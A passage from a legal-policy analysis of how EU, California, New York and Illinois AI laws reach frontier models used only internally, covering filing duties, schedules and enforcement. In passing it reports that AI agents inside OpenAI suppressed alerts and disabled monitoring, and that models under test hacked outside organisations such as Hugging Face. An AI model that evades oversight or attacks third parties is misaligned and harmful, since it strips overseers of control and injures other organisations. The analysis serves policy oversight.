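The contrary reading, that the duties don't cover models kept in-house, relies on the wording of Article 2(1)(a). The article applies to providers "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, but only to those "placing on the market" general-purpose models, and a court could reasonably assume that the difference was deliberate. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission also describes a model's "provider", the company that owes the duties, as one that places the model on the market, so a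 company that never does so would not be a provider.

On this view, Recital 97 can't fill the gap, because a recital helps interpret a law but can't override its articles. Pistillo uses this rule elsewhere in the memorandum to reject a broad reading of a different recital. He would answer that Recital 97 only clarifies what "placing on the market" means. That is a fair reply, but the Act already defines the phrase, so a judge might not think it needs much clarification.

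Recital 97 is probably the best evidence that the duties on models cover those kept in-house. It exempts some internal uses, but not uses of systemic-risk models. If internal use could never trigger the duties, there would have been little reason to include the exemption, and even less to limit it this way. But the passage can also be read as applying only to models that are already on the market and that the developer also uses in-house.

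Pistillo also points out that leaving internal models out would be odd, because the Act would then apply to some internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable general-purpose ones. This is a good reason for the law to cover internal models, but weaker evidence that it already does, since legislators sometimes leave gaps. In its summary of the memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Apollo Research accepts that internal models are not obviously within the Act's scope.

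The Commission hasn't settled the matter either. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply over a model's whole life, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. Both sides can accept this for a model that eventually goes on sale, so the duties would cover the earlier months when only staff were using it, but they disagree about models that never go on sale.

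In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official takes a different view of testing. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This seems sensible as policy, but it is hard to find a basis for it in Article 2, because a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around market release.

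Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer. The Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on its guidelines, though they are not law.

### A model that runs only on American servers

Suppose an American company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it on servers in Texas and never sells it. Whether the Act applies depends less on where the servers are than on who uses the model and where its outputs go.

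Under both readings, a company would owe the Commission no notification, however large the model, if all the users are in the United States and nothing they produce with it reaches Europe. Placing a model on the market means the EU market, and putting a system into service for one's own use counts only if it happens "in the Union". Recital 97 doesn't change this, because the company has put nothing into service in Europe.

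The two readings lead to different results if the company lets engineers in its Dublin office use the model remotely. On Pistillo's reading, the company has put an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, so the model counts as placed on the market. The company would then have to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties, and a signatory would have good reason to send a Model Report. On the contrary reading, the company still has no such duties because it has sold nothing. Pistillo's reading fits the purpose of the Act better here, but a court that followed the wording of Article 2(1)(a) closely could easily reject it.

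A company worried about the outcome could block its European staff from using the model. This would be somewhat inconvenient, but it would remove the Commission's clearest argument for jurisdiction.

In a third version, only American staff use the model, but they send its research results to colleagues in Dublin. Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to companies outside the EU when the output of their AI system "is used in the Union", and Pistillo thinks this could include results that European staff use. He may be right, but bringing the system within the Act's scope does not by itself require anyone to notify the Commission about the model or describe how staff use it. Article 2(1)(c) refers to AI systems, while the duties in Articles 52, 53 and 55 fall on providers of general-purpose models.

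In the most realistic case, the internal model helps build another model that the company sells in Europe. The European Commission's guidance provides a further argument for covering the internal model, because it counts internal processes that are "essential" for providing a product to third parties. If the internal model wrote most of the product's training code, the Commission could call it essential. The company could answer that its engineers would have managed without the model, only more slowly. It could also argue that a process entirely in Texas does not make the model available on the EU market.

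The Commission may be able to learn about the internal model without winning this argument. Because the product is on the market, the company has to document how it trained the product and assess the risks from its development. The Commission could ask which other models were used to build it. To answer truthfully, the company would have to disclose the internal model and its role in building the product, but not its other uses.

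### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations of a model, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn or recalled, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers on 11 September, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

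The power to request information is more useful for internal models than a recall, which would do little when no customers have the model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and any further information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission should be able to ask how a company's own staff use a model with systemic risk that is already on the market, because Article 55 covers risks from use. A company could refuse the same question about a model it had never put on the market by arguing that Article 55 doesn't apply.

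The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The office sent one set of requests, about safety and security, to developers of the most advanced models, and the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

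Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The title resembles a kind of request that Mondaq describes for AI systems, which companies may ignore but must not answer falsely. For general-purpose models, Mondaq says that requests under Article 91 require companies to produce information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that every company had replied, so nobody has had to test whether the letters were binding.

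According to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, the safety requests covered security (including whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of), testing by outside experts, and the monitoring of models after release. The question about monitoring was expressly about models on the market. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their Article 55 duties, which could in principle have covered internal use, but nothing the Commission has disclosed shows that it asked who uses these models inside the companies, or for what.

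In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had hacked outside organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. "Investigating" may suggest a more formal step than the Commission had taken. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on 9 November, Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible step after the requests for information.

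The Commission had sent the two companies a second, more specific round of questions on 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices since. Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their agents were doing.

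If she is right, a company could describe its internal deployment in good faith and still leave out things it didn't know. The Commission is preparing to rely less on companies' own accounts. It is building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and Mätzler notes that it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee could use that channel to report a manager who was using an internal model for private ends, which a test of the model's capabilities wouldn't reveal.

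The AI Office is also following the automation of AI research. On 16 November it included the subject in a briefing to the Act's Advisory Forum, whose members come from business and civil society (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model or found one in breach of the Act. It also has not publicly tested its powers on a model that a company keeps entirely in-house.

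## What must developers tell California about internal use?

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a frontier model that a company uses in-house and never sells, though it is unclear whether EU law does. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute alone, so it doesn't matter where the model runs or whether anyone outside the company can use it. A company with no presence in California might still argue that the state has no power over it.

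SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of academics and policy experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's principle of "trust but verify", under which companies disclose how they manage risks and others can check those disclosures. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)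 describes the law as a compromise that requires transparency without giving the state regulatory control.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. Later training counts towards the total. If a company trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and then retrains it every week with another 10^23, the 41st update takes the model over the threshold. These updates would not have triggered a notice under the federal rule that BIS proposed in 2024.

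The duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A revenue test is an odd choice for models that nobody sells, because money from investors isn't revenue. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars, train a model above the compute threshold, use it only for its own research and have none of these duties, unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue. If it started selling access in January 2027 and earned $3 billion that year, it would not count as large until January 2028.

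Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short report when they release a model. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the committee's analysis. That would have covered more companies, but not a laboratory with no revenue.

### What developers must publish

Each large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics, two of which directly concern internal use. The developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. Another topic is how the developer protects unreleased model weights from both its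 own staff and outsiders.

The committee notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. Companies have to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce these risks, and each can decide what "extensively" means. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use is the kind of step a company could commit to in its framework. Readers would then know that the company holds these reviews, but not that a new model had just passed one, because a framework describes policies and not individual models.

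A company must also follow its own framework, and breaking it is a violation of the law. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework's promises vague. A promise to assess internal use "where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to assess it every month. A company that materially weakens a promise must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Outsiders may not see the whole change, because companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

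The second public document is the *transparency report*, which is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

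Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. Developers therefore never owe a transparency report for using a model internally, or for giving it to an outside organisation mainly to evaluate it. The six weeks of staff use and outside testing of Mythos Preview before April 2026 required no report. If the model was above the compute threshold, a report became due when Anthropic gave its first partners access. OpenAI likewise owed no transparency report on the model that produced the hundreds of mathematics manuscripts it published in October, because it had not given anyone the model.

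### The internal-use summary

The internal-use summary is meant to cover the period before a model's release, when no transparency report is due. A large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of its frontier models. The reason, according to the committee's analysis, is that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The analysis quotes a warning by Bommasani and colleagues that sufficiently capable systems may learn to deceive people and circumvent oversight, so internal testing and safety controls need oversight as well.

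An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments. Amendments to address opponents' concerns replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, and most of the final wording gives companies some discretion over what to send.

The first is "summary", for which SB 53 sets no minimum length or required contents, although it does list four items for an incident report. A company might write that it had assessed the risk of its internal models escaping control and judged the risk low because it monitors them. That would arguably be a summary, even though it leaves out which models the company was using, how many copies were running and what they were doing. The company doesn't have to attach the assessment itself. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't call a risk low when its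 own tests showed otherwise, but the ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Even a long summary might contain little about how staff use a model, because the company is summarising a risk assessment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview discusses the model's uses and its risks. A summary of a document like that could keep the conclusions about risk and drop most of the description of use.

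The word "any" leaves open whether a company must make an assessment, and the sentence that creates the filing duty doesn't require one. On its own, that sentence could mean that a company must summarise every assessment it makes, or only that it must summarise one if it exists. Either way, a company with no assessment has nothing to summarise.

Any requirement to assess catastrophic risk from internal use can only come from the developer's own framework. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it assesses this risk, and must then do what it has described. A developer that commits to quarterly assessments will have something to send the state every quarter, but one that commits to an assessment only when a model passes some capability threshold may have nothing to send for a long time.

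A company might go further and write that it doesn't assess internal use. The committee's phrase "whether and how" gives some support for allowing this. But I think a court would probably reject it, because the law requires a description of how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use, which implies that the company must do so. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes.

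A company with nothing to summarise doesn't have to tell Cal OES so, whereas the proposed federal rule would have required it to tell BIS. If a company files nothing for a quarter, it may have made no assessment, chosen a longer schedule or broken the law, and Cal OES would have no easy way to tell which.

The law doesn't define "internal use" either. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a company could argue that training and testing are development, not use, and leave their risks out of the summary. That argument is weaker when a model helps build its successor, because writing the successor's training code is part of the successor's development but also plainly a use of the existing model.

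The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses and gives to Cal OES in writing. Nobody has to approve the schedule, and the law doesn't define "reasonable". Six months might well qualify. A year would be harder to defend, because a model can reach outside partners six weeks after its first internal use.

When Cal OES would receive a summary about Mythos Preview depends on when Anthropic assessed the model's internal use. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If Anthropic's first three months ran from that date, Cal OES could have learned about the model from a summary at the end of March, a week before Anthropic published the system card. But the *Alignment Risk Update* is dated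 7 April. If that was the first finished assessment of the model's internal use, a summary of it might not have been due until the end of June, on either a quarterly or a six-monthly schedule. If Anthropic had instead finished the assessment in early July, the summary would have been due by the end of September on the quarterly schedule and by the end of December on the six-monthly one.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

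The definition of catastrophic risk limits all of these documents. A risk counts if it is foreseeable and material, and if the way a company develops, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model would contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

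- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

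The single-incident rule and the exclusion for shares can keep large losses below the threshold. Suppose an unsupervised internal agent steals $300 million from each of four companies in unrelated attacks. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single theft reaches the threshold. If another attack costs a rival $200 million to repair and lowers its market value by $20 billion, only the $200 million counts.

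"Foreseeable and material" leaves more to the company's judgement, because the law doesn't say how likely a harm must be. One company might treat a 1% chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack as material, and another might not. Both should still send a summary if they have made an assessment, since one that finds little risk still counts. SB 53 supports this reading by describing the filing channel as one for assessments of "the potential for" catastrophic risk.

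The condition about human oversight matters most for deliberate misuse. If an internal agent attacks a power company on its own and does enough damage, the attack fits the definition. If a chief executive orders the attack and supervises it closely, the model is acting under human supervision and hasn't evaded its user's control, because it is doing what the user wants. The company could leave this scenario out of its assessment unless the attack involves one of the listed weapons. A rogue employee is a slightly harder case, since one could argue that a model working against company policy has escaped its developer's control, but that argument hardly works when the people who set the policy order the attack.

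Other uses of a model, such as influencing an election or monitoring the company's own employees, fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk because they don't kill people or destroy property. Automating AI research isn't on the list of harms, so a company whose models did most of its research would have to assess that automation only as a possible cause of a listed harm, such as a model evading control. In November 2026, a panel of experts advising Newsom proposed that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

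SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract forbade a company to disclose that it was running a particular model for the government, the company could presumably leave that work out of its summary.

### Who can read the summaries

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers to submit internal-use summaries and incident reports confidentially through an online portal run by the center, which is part of Cal OES. The agency must protect the internal-use summaries from unauthorised access and let only "personnel with a specific need to know" see them. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers can't obtain them by request. Legislators justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise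 the response to an incident.

There is a good case for some secrecy, because an honest summary might describe a weakness in a company's monitoring that an attacker, or a model with internet access, could exploit. But SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers submit, and doesn't require it to review internal-use summaries. The law also expressly allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention internal-use summaries there.

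It is unclear whether Cal OES may share the summaries anyway. The legislature named two kinds of report that officials can pass on, and a court might infer that it left out the summaries on purpose. But the law doesn't require the personnel who need to know to work for Cal OES. The attorney general can also sue a company for failing to file a compliant summary, and it would be strange if the lawyers on the case couldn't read the summary.

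From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor containing anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't require it to include anything from the internal-use summaries, even the number Cal OES received. Cal OES could include the number of incidents associated with internal use, because each incident report must state whether there was such a link. That number wouldn't show how widely companies use their models internally.

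A separate annual review could change which companies file. By 1 January 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department invites public comments on these three terms on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It could propose a test other than revenue, which would cover well-funded laboratories that have no products to sell. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk or the meaning of internal use.

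### The first year

The portal was available by 11 May 2026, the date of an archived copy of the Cal OES page that links to it. The page doesn't give an opening date, so it isn't clear whether companies could use the portal at the end of March, when the first quarterly summaries might have been due.

As of early December 2026, no internal-use summary appears to be public. Cal OES doesn't appear to have disclosed how many it has received, which companies sent them or what schedules the companies chose. Companies may well have filed on time. SB 53 restricts what the state does with the summaries but doesn't stop a company from publishing its own.

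On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit gives a rare view of what the state knows, or is willing to say in public. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that the true extent of the risk is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI disputes this and points to the technical and independent reports it has published about the attack.

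As evidence about internal deployment, Bonta cited OpenAI's October announcement that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is very close to the risk of "circumventing oversight mechanisms" that a framework must address, so a good internal-use summary should have covered it if OpenAI had assessed it. The suit doesn't show whether any summary did. Bonta's office may not have seen any summaries, or may have avoided quoting a confidential filing in a public complaint.

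On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published advice on putting the law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by lead writer Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others, argues that California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risks for years. Those choices include which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. The paper also recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group behind the 2025 report and now works at Anthropic.

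Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while enabling government bodies to verify their claims. For internal use, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Cal OES receives a summary of a company's assessment but not the assessment itself, and SB 53 gives it no express power to demand more. But Cal OES controls the filing channel and could add questions to the form about which models the summary covers, what staff use them for, and whether the company made any assessment that quarter. Companies could probably refuse to answer questions that go beyond the law, but Cal OES would know which companies had refused.

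## What do New York and Illinois add?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out quite different from California's SB 53, but the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, uses most of California's wording, including the requirement for an internal-use summary. New York also created an office that can write rules about these reports, which California did not. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to file a summary under either yet.

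### How the RAISE Act changed

The New York legislature passed the original bill in June 2025. It applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It required them to publish a safety and security protocol. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the protocol had to cover cybersecurity, testing and ways to reduce the risk of "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers could redact the published version, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could see an unredacted copy, according to Mondaq. The bill also banned developers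 from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that she did so on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced the original text with one based on California's law and postponed the start date, originally 90 days after she signed the bill.

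The amended Act doesn't include the ban on unsafe deployment. Under it, a company can release a model that it found dangerous in its own tests, provided it publishes the required documents, doesn't mislead anyone about the risk and follows its own framework. Keeping the ban would not have restricted internal use, because the amended Act, like California's law, doesn't count internal use as deployment.

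The attorney general also lost access to unredacted copies. Companies must keep the redacted material for five years, but the amended Act doesn't entitle her to read it, so she would probably have to demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit.

The change in coverage matters more for internal deployment. New York replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. A laboratory that spent $400 million on training and sold nothing would have been a "large developer" under the original bill, but under the amended Act it has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer.

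In exchange, New York gained sections on reporting, registration and rulemaking. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists these sections, but Public.Law's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which shows the Act as first signed, does not. The threshold for catastrophic harm also fell from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The amended Act is probably better than the original for learning about internal deployment, because the original did not require regular filings on internal use.

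### What New York requires from January 2027

New York requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The wording is the same as California's and leaves the same doubts about what a summary must contain and whether a company has to assess the risk at all. New York is slightly stricter than California about the published framework, which must describe "in detail" how the company handles internal-use risks, so a company would find it harder to claim there that it doesn't have to assess them.

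New York also gives the state more control over timing than California does, because the office that receives the summaries must agree to any schedule that isn't quarterly.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that, under current guidance, summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. A model that staff start using on 1 April could be in use for four months before the state receives a summary on 30 July. If a company followed the Claude Mythos Preview timetable in 2027, starting internal use on 24 February and giving outside partners access on 7 April, the summary would be due on 30 April, provided the company had finished an assessment by the end of March.

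The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's law has no such clause for summaries. The public can't obtain the summaries through New York's freedom of information law, although the exemption has what looks like a drafting mistake: it refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the exemption therefore doesn't cover them, but a court would probably apply it as the legislature intended.

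New York's law is narrower than California's in one respect. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Suppose a company sells one model in New York and keeps a more capable one on servers in Texas, used only by its staff in San Francisco. The company could leave the second model out of its New York summary. If an employee in Manhattan used that model through an internal tool, the state could argue that the model was operating partly in New York, but the Act doesn't define "operating".

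#### Registration and ownership

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the state's costs. The Act lists operating a model separately from deploying it, so these requirements seem to cover companies that only use a model internally there.

The statement must give the company's names, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially.

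The state will therefore learn who owns the private companies that build frontier models, which is useful for understanding who might influence those companies, but not necessarily who controls them. The statement might omit a founder who owns 3% of a private company and has a decisive say on its board, or one who owns 13% of a listed company's shares but holds most of the votes. It also doesn't have to list who may give instructions to the company's models.

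The Act doesn't explain how the state should divide its costs among the companies. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* (2026) reports that New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the law. If ten companies split that equally, each would pay about $1 million.

After a hearing, New York can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to be required to register. If a company fails to send a required document, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

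### Could New York decide what a summary must contain?

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) administers the Act. It is part of the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". Under the same section, it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would improve safety and transparency.

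The first of these powers probably lets DIGIT set the contents of an internal-use summary, because the Act requires a summary without defining one. DIGIT could require companies to name each model, give the date when staff began using it, and describe its main uses and safeguards. It could also require a company that has no assessment to say so in writing. A vague summary would then no longer be a "compliant document", and the attorney general could seek a penalty. The legislature's findings support such a rule, since they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

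It would be harder for DIGIT to make a company assess risks that it hasn't assessed, or report on uses with no obvious connection to catastrophic risk. DIGIT would probably need the second power to do either. A company could object that "may consider" allows the office to think about new requirements but not to impose them. That reading would make the sentence almost pointless, because the office could think about new requirements without a law allowing it to.

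A better objection is that any new requirement must be consistent with the Act's purpose. The findings mention transparency in general, but most of the Act is about catastrophic risk. A question about who can give instructions to an internal model would arguably fit that purpose, because a rogue employee might use the model to help make a weapon, but a question about whether executives use the model to plan lobbying probably wouldn't.

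DIGIT could also use the registration form, which must contain "all the information required by the office", to ask which frontier models a company is running internally. Starting to use a new model would then arguably be a material change, so the company would have to renew its statement without waiting for the end of the quarter. Companies could object that the legislature meant the form for names, owners and contacts. If DIGIT could still require an answer, New York would have something close to a notice of each new internal deployment, which neither California's law nor the proposed federal rule provided.

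The section lists sending frameworks to DIGIT as an example of a possible new requirement. The public can already read the redacted versions online, so this would be most useful if DIGIT asked for the unredacted ones. The state could then recover some of the access that the attorney general lost in the amendment.

### What New York has done so far

As of early December 2026, DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rule. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the new office's first full-time appointment on 21 September, that of Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that existing DFS staff were already working on the law and that more full-time staff would follow.

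The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. DIGIT must publish a list of companies that have filed, but none appears to be public yet. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

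Hochul has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which will test AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it may learn little about unreleased models.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two states' laws. It also requires companies to send internal-use summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a company needs the agency's agreement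 to file less often than every three months.

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives no separate date for the summaries, so that duty seems to begin then. Companies don't have to publish a framework under Illinois law until 1 January 2028, when annual outside audits also begin. For the first year, then, companies will have to summarize any assessments they make, but Illinois won't require a framework that commits them to making any. This may not matter much in practice, because the duty covers "any" assessment, including those made under California or New York frameworks.

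Illinois's registration rules are close to New York's, with the same ownership thresholds and daily fine, but Illinois requires companies to renew their statements every year. Its summary requirement has no clause limiting it to models that operate in the state, so a company would find it harder to leave out a model that only its Californian staff use.

Illinois also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which the RAISE Act does not do. A developer may not punish them for telling the state about a violation of the Illinois act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share employees' reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in the report. That exception could help an employee who discovers that an executive is misusing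 a model, though only if the misuse violates the act or could cause a catastrophe.

The Act gives the Illinois agency no general power to make rules. It can choose the questions on the registration form, but it would have a much harder time than DIGIT defining what an internal-use summary must contain.

### The three states compared

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 |
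| **Recipient** | Cal OES | DIGIT, within DFS | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| **Internal-use filing** | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Summary every three months, or on another schedule DIGIT accepts | Summary every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts |
| **Public or confidential** | Confidential | Confidential, but DIGIT may share it with other government bodies | Confidential |
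| **Power to make rules** | No general power | Yes, and may consider extra reporting requirements | No general power |

New York's rulemaking power is the difference most likely to affect what governments learn about internal deployment. The three states request the same summary, so a company could save effort by sending all of them one document. If New York's DIGIT required more detail, California and Illinois might receive it too. A company could instead write a fuller version for New York alone, but it would then have to keep its accounts of the same risks consistent.

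DIGIT's power to share summaries could reduce the advantage of giving states different summaries. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Cal OES could then compare the summary it received with New York's. The states would first need to agree to keep the reports confidential, because New York's exemption applies only to its own freedom of information law and doesn't bind agencies in other states.

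## Did the incident rules work when models under test broke into other companies in 2026?

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was the first serious test of a duty to report incidents, and California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and learned that OpenAI's models were responsible because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

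### The attack and its discovery

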